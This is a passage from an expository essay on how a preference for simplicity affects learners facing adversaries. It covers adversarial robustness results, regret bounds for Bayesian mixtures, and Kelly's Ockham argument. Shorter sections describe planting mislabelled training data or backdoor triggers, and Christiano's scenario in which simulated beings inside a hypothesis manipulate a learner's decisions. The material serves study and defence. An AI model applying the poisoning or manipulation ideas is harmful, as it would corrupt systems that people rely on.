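Sanyal and colleagues identify a second cause of fragility, unrelated to simple boundaries. If a network memorises a wrong label for one picture, an adversary can fool it on similar pictures by moving them slightly towards the mislabelled one. They prove that any classifier that perfectly fits mislabelled data is vulnerable, as long as the data form tight clusters and there are enough examples for each cluster to contain a wrong label.

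Adversarial training reduces this kind of memorisation. When the researchers gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST digits, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, of which 994 had random labels. (About 9,000 digits had random labels, so it still fitted most of them.)

Adversarial training also keeps networks from memorising rare but correct examples, which partly explains why robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that even the best robust image models score 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points below the median ordinary model. Adversarial training seems to allow complex boundaries while discouraging the memorising of exceptions, and a learner can't do both by adjusting a single bias strength λ.

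### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a more general argument for large models. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. If L is small, a small alteration can't change the output much. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each with d dimensions, and fits the labels more closely than their random noise should allow. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

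L ≥ √(nd/p)

A model generally needs only about n parameters to fit n labels. But with that many parameters, its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, is at least √d for inputs with d dimensions, or about 28 for a picture of 784 pixels. To fit the noise in the labels and also keep L small, the model needs about nd parameters.

The proof uses the fact that if high-dimensional data are spread out like points on a sphere, a function with a small L has nearly the same value almost everywhere. The probability that such a function matches n random labels of 1 and −1 is at most about e^(−nd/L²). If the learner can choose among N functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large, so a fit is unlikely unless log N is at least nd/L². A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions,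 so p must be at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Up to a constant factor, log N is also the number of bits needed to pick out one function from N. Fitting the noise smoothly therefore takes a hypothesis of about nd/L² bits, whereas listing n two-way labels takes n bits. A learner that minimises description length has no reason to choose the longer hypothesis. The law also doesn't apply to a learner that leaves the noise unfitted, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early might avoid the need for a large model. The law is a good reason to use a large network if training will fit every label, but it gives little reason to weaken the preference for simplicity.

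Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust model needs 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST. In earlier experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust model needs at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, although the robust networks of the time had at most about 1 billion. They call these comparisons "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows the effective number of dimensions of a set of photographs.

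*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the law's assumption about how the data are spread and proves a weaker bound, √(n/p). *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture that inspired the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for common two-layer networks with weights of any size. The law can fail for deeper networks with unlimited weights, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing three-layer networks that break it.

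von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, proved a version for classifiers, based on the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance grew as networks became wider, although their fully connected networks were right on only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Size alone doesn't make a model robust, however. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a proof that models whose features are random and stay fixed during training remain fragile at any size. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that in one setting, training produces a fragile network even though robust ones exist. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a network with 79 million parameters and better-chosen training settings beat the previous record holder,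 which had 267 million, by one percentage point under attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that one attack on text-scoring models succeeded more often against larger ones.

### Changing the bias directly

Unlike these studies, Chang and colleagues varied the preference for simplicity itself, using CLIP models that they then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In a model built on a vision transformer, they rescaled some internal weights, which could make the preference stronger or weaker. They measured the preference by how strongly a model responded to broad patterns compared with fine detail.

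| Simplicity bias (scaling factor) | Unaltered images | Gradient-based attack (PGD) | Score-based attack (Pixle) | New test images | Snow, blur and other corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker (1.5) | 97.7% | 32.5% | 90.6% | not reported | 90.3% |
| Weaker (1.2) | 97.9% | 22.6% | 91.5% | 93.9% | 90.9% |
| Unchanged (1.0) | 98.1% | 21.7% | 92.6% | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Stronger (0.9) | 98.0% | 17.3% | 90.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |

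As the bias toward simplicity weakened, accuracy rose from 17.3% to 32.5% under the gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internals to calculate its alterations. Pixle is an attack that rearranges pixels using only the scores the model gives each answer. The unchanged model did best against Pixle and ordinary image corruption. The model with the stronger bias was slightly more accurate on new test images of the same ten classes.

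The researchers could only strengthen the bias in two other models, both ResNets. At the strongest bias they tested against attacks, ResNet-50's accuracy under the gradient-based attack fell from 41.2% to 26.6%. Its accuracy on the new test images rose from 90.2% to 92.3%, though a still stronger bias lowered it to about 91%. As the bias grew, its accuracy against Pixle rose from 15.6% to 17.8%, then fell to 3.6%. On wildlife photographs from a different collection, the ResNets did best with a slightly stronger bias than usual, and the transformer did best with a slightly weaker one.

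Some of the gains against gradient-based attacks may not be real. Another attack of this type, with the same limit on how far it could change each pixel, left the transformer at least 80% accurate at every setting. The attacks clearly missed some harmful alterations, so a weaker bias may have made these alterations harder to find without removing them.

There is less support for the earlier claim that a stronger bias protects a model against alterations computed on a different model. In that test, Chang and colleagues varied the bias only in the model used to compute the alterations, not in the model under attack. Alterations from the model with the strongest bias did slightly more damage, lowering the attacked model's accuracy to 53.5% instead of 55.3%. An adversary could use this result, but it doesn't show which bias a defender should choose.

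### What follows for attacks during training

Most of these results come from models trained on data that no adversary had altered. They suggest that a weaker simplicity bias helps against small, carefully computed alterations, but they don't show that it would help a learner reject a planted shortcut or trigger. A model that is robust to small alterations can still have a backdoor, because the trigger can be a large change, such as an added hat. The extra parameters that the law of robustness requires may also add spare capacity, which a backdoor needs.

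Memorised mistakes connect the two kinds of attack. Sanyal and colleagues warn that an adversary could plant wrong labels in a training set to make the model easy to fool later, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary tests. They trained networks on noisy copies of a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1, with some labels flipped at random. In one version, the error on ordinary test images stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates, while the error under attack rose sharply.

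An adversary who chose which labels to flip could probably succeed with fewer flips, since the proof requires only one wrong label in each cluster. The best protection would be a learner that doesn't memorise isolated exceptions, so in this case a stronger preference for simplicity should make the model harder to fool with altered inputs.

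## The most an adversary can cost a learner that favours simplicity

A learner that settles on a single hypothesis is easy to mislead, because an adversary only has to choose data so that the shortest hypothesis that fits is false. A learner can instead use a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of every hypothesis, giving more weight to shorter ones and to those that have predicted well. Whatever data the adversary chooses, the mixture can't predict much worse than the best short hypothesis.

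### A limit that holds for all data

Suppose the data are a sequence x of zeros and ones, and the learner states a probability for each symbol before seeing it. Its log loss on a symbol is the number of bits needed to encode that symbol, or −log₂ of the probability the learner gave it. Added up over the rounds, the losses equal −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave to the whole sequence. For a mixture with a simplicity prior, this probability is

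P(x) = Σ 2^−K(h) · p_h(x)

where p_h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to the sequence, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

P(x) ≥ 2^−K(h) · p_h(x)

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

learner's loss ≤ loss of h + K(h)

The learner's regret against h (how much more it loses than h does) is therefore at most K(h) bits. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the same result for any starting weights in *Solomonoff Induction*, with −log₂ of h's weight in place of K(h). The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the limit holds even if an adversary picks each symbol after seeing the learner's probabilities.

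Suppose a false hypothesis is 10 bits long and the true one is 30. The adversary lets both predict perfectly for 1,000 rounds, then writes a symbol that only the true one predicted. The learner gave that symbol a probability of about one in a million, so it loses about 20 bits in that round. But the false hypothesis gave the symbol a probability of zero, so the learner rules it out permanently. The adversary can do the same with other false hypotheses, but the learner's total regret against the true one never exceeds 30 bits.

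The limit also caps the number of mistakes. Whenever the learner gives the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least one bit. If a 30-bit hypothesis predicts everything perfectly, this can happen at most 30 times, however long the sequence.

In general, no method of naming the next symbol can guarantee fewer mistakes than the mixture. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter considers a class of 2^n sequences, one for each way the first n symbols could turn out. Any predictor that follows a fixed rule gets all of the first n symbols wrong on one of these sequences. With 2^30 equally weighted hypotheses, an adversary can force any such predictor to make 30 mistakes, and the mixture never makes more than 30.

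### What the limit means in money

Suppose the learner bets on each symbol at even odds, so that a dollar on the right symbol comes back as two and a dollar on the wrong one is lost. In every round it divides all its money between 0 and 1 in proportion to its probabilities. Its money is then multiplied by twice the probability it gave to the actual symbol. Starting with $1, it has 2^n · P(x) dollars after n rounds, and someone who bets in the same way on hypothesis h has 2^n · p_h(x). By the inequality above,

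learner's money ≥ 2^−K(h) × money of someone who bet on h

The learner is like an investor who splits a fund among hypotheses, giving each hypothesis h a share 2^−K(h) of the starting money and using only that share to bet on h's predictions. The fund is always worth at least as much as the part bet on h's predictions.

If K(h) is 20 bits, the learner may end up with only about a millionth of what the other person has. After 20 rounds in which h is always right, the other person has turned $1 into about $1 million, and the learner is guaranteed only its original dollar. After 40 rounds, the other person has about $1.1 trillion and the learner has at least $1 million, so the guaranteed fraction is still about a millionth.

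Over many small bets, this fixed initial loss matters less and less. Suppose h gives one symbol a 60% chance in each round, and that symbol comes up 60% of the time. Betting on h then earns about 2% a round, so the learner needs about 690 rounds to make up for a loss of 20 bits.

Hutter gives an example with fixed stakes. A dealer uses a hidden rule to choose which of two dice to throw. The dice have different proportions of black and white faces. The player stakes $3 on a colour and gets $5 back if it comes up. Someone who knew the rule would earn about 33 cents a round on average. A learner that doesn't know the rule can expect to be in profit within about 229 rounds per bit of the rule's length, or about 4,600 rounds for a 20-bit rule.

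### One bet that can't be undone

These guarantees limit the learner's total loss but not when it happens. An adversary can let a false hypothesis succeed until the learner has a great deal at stake, then make it fail. In the example with the 10-bit and 30-bit hypotheses, a learner that bets in proportion to its probabilities loses all but about two millionths of its money in that round, even though it has made only one mistake.

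Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, proves a limit on losses of any kind that is proportional to the largest possible loss in one round. If someone who knew the truth would lose nothing, the learner's expected loss is at most about 1.4 times K(h) times that largest loss. When K(h) is 20 bits, the limit is about 28 times the largest loss. For a person who risks a dollar a day, this limits the expected loss to about $28, but a limit of 28 houses doesn't help someone who risks their only house. The result also assumes that the learner's actions don't influence what happens next, whereas a fraudster may wait until the victim has invested enough.

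A learner can protect itself by staking less. If it holds back 1% of its money in every round, it always keeps at least that 1%. This can cost up to 1% of its money per round, which over 100 rounds comes to as much as 63% of what it would otherwise have had. That may be worth paying if one failure would be disastrous. Lowering the learner's confidence in the simple hypothesis would also help, but it can limit its stake without changing its preference for simplicity.

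### Whether another preference would cost less

The starting weights can't add up to more than 1, so giving one hypothesis more weight means giving others less. Suppose there are 2^K rules of each length K from 1 to 100 bits, or about 2^101 rules in total. A learner with no preference gives them all the same weight, so its regret against any one rule can reach 101 bits. A learner that favours short rules can give each of the 100 lengths the same total weight and split it equally among the rules of that length. Its regret against a rule of length K is then at most K plus about 7 bits.

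The preference for simplicity reduces the limit from 101 bits to 17 if the truth is a 10-bit rule, but raises it from 101 to 107 if the truth is a 100-bit rule. Halving the bias strength λ gives limits of 57 and 102 bits for these two rules, and doubling it gives 20 and 200. An adversary who could choose the truth would choose a long rule, so having no preference is slightly safer in the worst case. But giving up the preference is a poor trade, because it raises the limit by 84 bits when the truth is short and lowers it by only 6 when the truth is long.

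Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many hypotheses, because they would add up to infinity. The weights must shrink along the list, and the learner can choose only the order. Hutter shows that the weights 2^−K are a safe choice. If a short program can compute some other set of weights, the learner that uses 2^−K has bounds only a small constant worse, for every hypothesis, than a learner that uses those weights. Hutter admits that this is something of a "bootstrap argument", because it considers only weights that are simple to describe.

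Hutter's analysis also gives some support to a weaker preference for simplicity. No predictor can match a mixture in every environment and beat it in one, but a predictor may do slightly worse in one environment to do better in another. The possible gain depends on the ratio of the two environments' weights. By accepting one extra unit of loss in a simple environment, a learner might avoid up to a million units in one that is 20 bits more complex. Whether this trade makes sense depends on how likely the complex environment is, and a learner that trusts its simplicity prior already considers it a million times less likely.

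### What happens without any preference

The learner with equal weights could still learn in that example because its list contained only rules of at most 100 bits. Without such a limit, a learner that considers every sequence equally likely gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, even after 999 ones in a row, just as the learner with 19 possible answers stayed at 1/19.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to evolution. If every possible rule is equally common in the first generation of creatures, those that survive a series of tests still do no better than chance on a new input, so past selection helps only if some rules were more common than others in the first generation.

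Hutter shows that every predictor is wrong half the time on average across a suitable class of environments. A learner that beats chance in some of these environments must therefore do worse than chance in others, and an adversary will look for those.

At even odds, a learner with no preference for simplicity bets half its money on each symbol and always gets back what it bet, so it never gains or loses money, whatever the adversary does. This might seem a good reason to give up the preference when facing a very capable adversary.

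However, the mixture includes the short hypothesis "every symbol is a coin toss". If that hypothesis takes 5 bits to describe, the learner that favours simplicity always keeps at least 1/32 of its starting money, whatever the adversary does. It therefore never does more than 5 bits worse than a learner with no preference, and its preference lets it learn any short rule that the data follow. The guarantee covers only the starting money, so an adversary can still take nearly everything the learner has won since.

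### An adversary that can run the learner

The limit of K(h) bits applies only to hypotheses in the mixture, and an adversary can construct one outside it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought a universal method of prediction should eventually learn every pattern a computer can generate, and that a computer should be able to carry it out.

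Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can do both, using the same trick as Legg's adversary. If a computer can run the predictor, it can also generate a sequence that always continues with a symbol to which the predictor assigns probability 1/2 or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol, while a hypothesis that describes how to generate the sequence loses nothing.

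After a million symbols the predictor's regret is at least a million bits. This doesn't contradict the limit, because no mixture that a computer can run contains the hypothesis that defeats it. A mixture of all computable predictors would contain it, but can't be run. Solomonoff's theory, as made precise by the mathematician Leonid Levin, gets around this by enlarging the class of hypotheses. Sterkenburg shows that a computer can then only approximate the predictions, with no way to determine how close the approximation is. Any program that stops refining the approximation and outputs a prediction is again a computable predictor, so the same construction defeats it.

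The learner remains as exposed as before if it expands its mixture to include the rival that defeated it, because the enlarged mixture has a rival of its own. Ebtekar and colleagues note that this new rival takes hardly any longer to run than the enlarged mixture. Each addition also makes the learner slower.

The construction works against a computable predictor whether it prefers simple hypotheses, prefers complicated ones or has no preference. This is therefore no reason for the learner to change its preference. Keeping the adversary from seeing or copying the learner would help more.

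Random guessing also helps a learner that must name one symbol in each round. Suppose it has only two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1". If it follows a fixed rule, the adversary can make it wrong in every one of 10,000 rounds. One of the two hypotheses is right in at least 5,000 of those rounds, so the learner's regret is at least 5,000 mistakes.

A better method multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a fixed factor below 1 every time it is wrong. In each round, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current weights, and copies its guess. This is a randomised version of a method called Hedge, which Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, use to average forecasts while an adversary chooses the outcomes. With a well-chosen factor, the expected regret over n rounds against a hypothesis with starting weight w is at most

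√(n · ln(1/w) / 2)

For the two hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59 mistakes instead of at least 5,000. Against a 20-bit hypothesis, it is about 263. The adversary may know all the weights but must not know the random choice before writing the symbol. It can still make the learner wrong about half the time by writing unpredictable symbols, but then neither hypothesis does much better.

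Randomizing gives little protection when there is only one decision. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over their savings still has a 50% chance of losing them.

### Rivals who know something the learner doesn't

The length of a rival hypothesis can greatly exaggerate its advantage. If a rival's program includes a million random digits unrelated to the data, it is more than a million bits long, but the digits don't help it predict anything. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a better limit for an idealised learner, which uses Solomonoff's mixture and can look up everything it already knows:

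learner's loss − rival's loss ≤ I(rival : data) + constant

Here I(rival : data) is the number of bits the learner would save in encoding the data if it could read the rival's program. The constant depends only on which universal computer the learner uses.

Suppose an adversary fills part of the data with the results of 1,000 coin tosses. An accomplice with a list of the results can beat the learner by about 1,000 bits. Someone without the list can't expect to beat it by more than a few bits, whatever their program or preferences. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create information about the data, even by using random numbers. To match the accomplice, an outsider therefore needs the list or something else that reveals the results.

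This is the best theoretical support for using more evidence. Once the learner has a general enough mixture, switching to a different preference can help it only a little, unless the new preference reflects some knowledge about the data. It is better to look for that knowledge and have the learner keep its current preference.

The result compares the learner only with its rivals. If nobody could have foreseen what the adversary did, the learner may lose heavily yet have almost no regret. The result also ignores computing time. An ordinary rival may do better than a practical learner by finding a pattern that the learner had no time to look for.

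Sterkenburg doubts that results of this kind justify a preference for simplicity. Solomonoff's mixture succeeds on every computable pattern because it gives every hypothesis some weight, and many other weightings would do the same. One can also describe the same family of predictors without mentioning program length. Two members of the family can give a particular sequence very different probabilities, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. Sterkenburg recommends thinking about which assumptions suit the problem instead of trying to approximate a universal method.

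Ebtekar and colleagues partly agree. They favour hypotheses that are easy to reach from what the learner already has, rather than hypotheses that are simple in an absolute sense. Sterkenburg is right about the long run, where a learner can succeed with nearly any weights. But the weights still determine how much the learner can lose before then, and an adversary may act well before that point.

### Changing one's mind as seldom as possible

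The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends Occam's razor without using probabilities or program length. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), he imagines a device that emits particles at irregular times and stops after some finite number. A scientist must eventually settle on the correct total, but never learns that the device has stopped.

Under Occam's razor, a scientist should name the number of particles seen so far. A scientist who does this changes their mind at most once for each new particle. Suppose another scientist has seen two particles but says "three" in advance. An adversary can withhold the third particle until this scientist returns to "two", which they must eventually do to be right if no more particles appear. The adversary then releases the third particle, and the scientist has to say "three" again. This scientist has changed their mind twice, while one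 who said "two" until the third particle appeared has done so once.

In Kelly's argument, Nature acts as an adversary, and preferring simple theories keeps the worst-case number of changes of mind as low as possible. Nature can force an extra change of mind on any learner who skips ahead to a more complex theory. Kelly doesn't claim that the simplest theory is probably true.

Counting changes of mind is the wrong measure for a learner facing a fraudster, though, because a learner can believe a false theory for any length of time and still change their mind as rarely as possible. A victim who trusts a Ponzi scheme until it collapses changes their mind only once. In one of Kelly's statistical examples, the true values of two quantities are 0.05 and 0.005. After about 200 observations, a standard method first gives zero for both. It corrects the first value at about 30,000 observations and the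 second only after millions. The method changes its answer as rarely as possible, but the answer is wrong nearly all the time.

Another objection is that Kelly's simplicity depends on what the learner can observe and what question it asks. As *Kevin T. Kelly’s Ockham Efficiency Theorem* explains, a theory that is complex in this sense can pass for a simple one for a while, but not the reverse. A world with 256 kinds of particle can look like a world with 254 until the last two turn up. By description length, though, 256 may be the simpler number, since it can be written as 2⁸.

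One reader of that essay raised the case of a device that has given off a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. Most people would expect another in ten seconds, but Kelly's rule gives no reason to expect it if the question is how many particles there will be in total. The essay's author replied that one can instead ask whether the device *always* gives off a particle every ten seconds or only sometimes does. "Always" is then the simpler answer, because a device that does so only sometimes can produce the same observations as one that always does. The rule then predicts another particle, but only after somebody has chosen the question that leads to that prediction.

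Kelly considers the dependence an advantage. Relabelling the data can change how well the data compress, but it doesn't change which theories can imitate which. Another reader complained that the rules of the game, in which Nature is as hostile as possible, seem designed to make Occam's razor win. That is less of a problem when there really is an adversary. A more serious problem is that the adversary may control what the learner can observe. Madoff's fraud could imitate an honest fund only because investors saw his statements and not his account at the clearing company.

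### Adversaries inside the hypotheses

So far the adversary has controlled the data, but Paul Christiano has argued that it could also be part of a hypothesis. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve there. Some of them might work out that a powerful learner elsewhere uses a simplicity prior to make important decisions. They could then produce a sequence that matches the learner's data and put it where a short program can easily find it. After predicting correctly for a long time, they could change one prediction to influence a decision in their favour. The true hypothesis might even be longer than theirs, because it has to specify where in its universe the learner's data appear.

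One reply relies on the limit on the learner's regret. Every false prediction lowers the weight of the adversary's hypothesis, so with enough data the hypothesis either predicts accurately or loses its influence. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and one false prediction may be enough for the adversary to succeed if it leads to an irreversible decision. The guarantee can also fail when the learner's predictions affect the events it predicts.

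Critics also say that no real system could consider hypotheses that contain whole universes, and that a penalty on computing time would exclude them. Defenders answer that a learner wouldn't have to simulate those universes in detail. It would need only a preference for simplicity, enough intelligence to reason about who might be simulating it, and hypotheses that directly predict its own observations. Others doubt that any sensible reasoner would come to trust such a speculative chain of reasoning. Nobody has shown that a practical learner would, but the worry is about systems that could reason about such things far better than people can.
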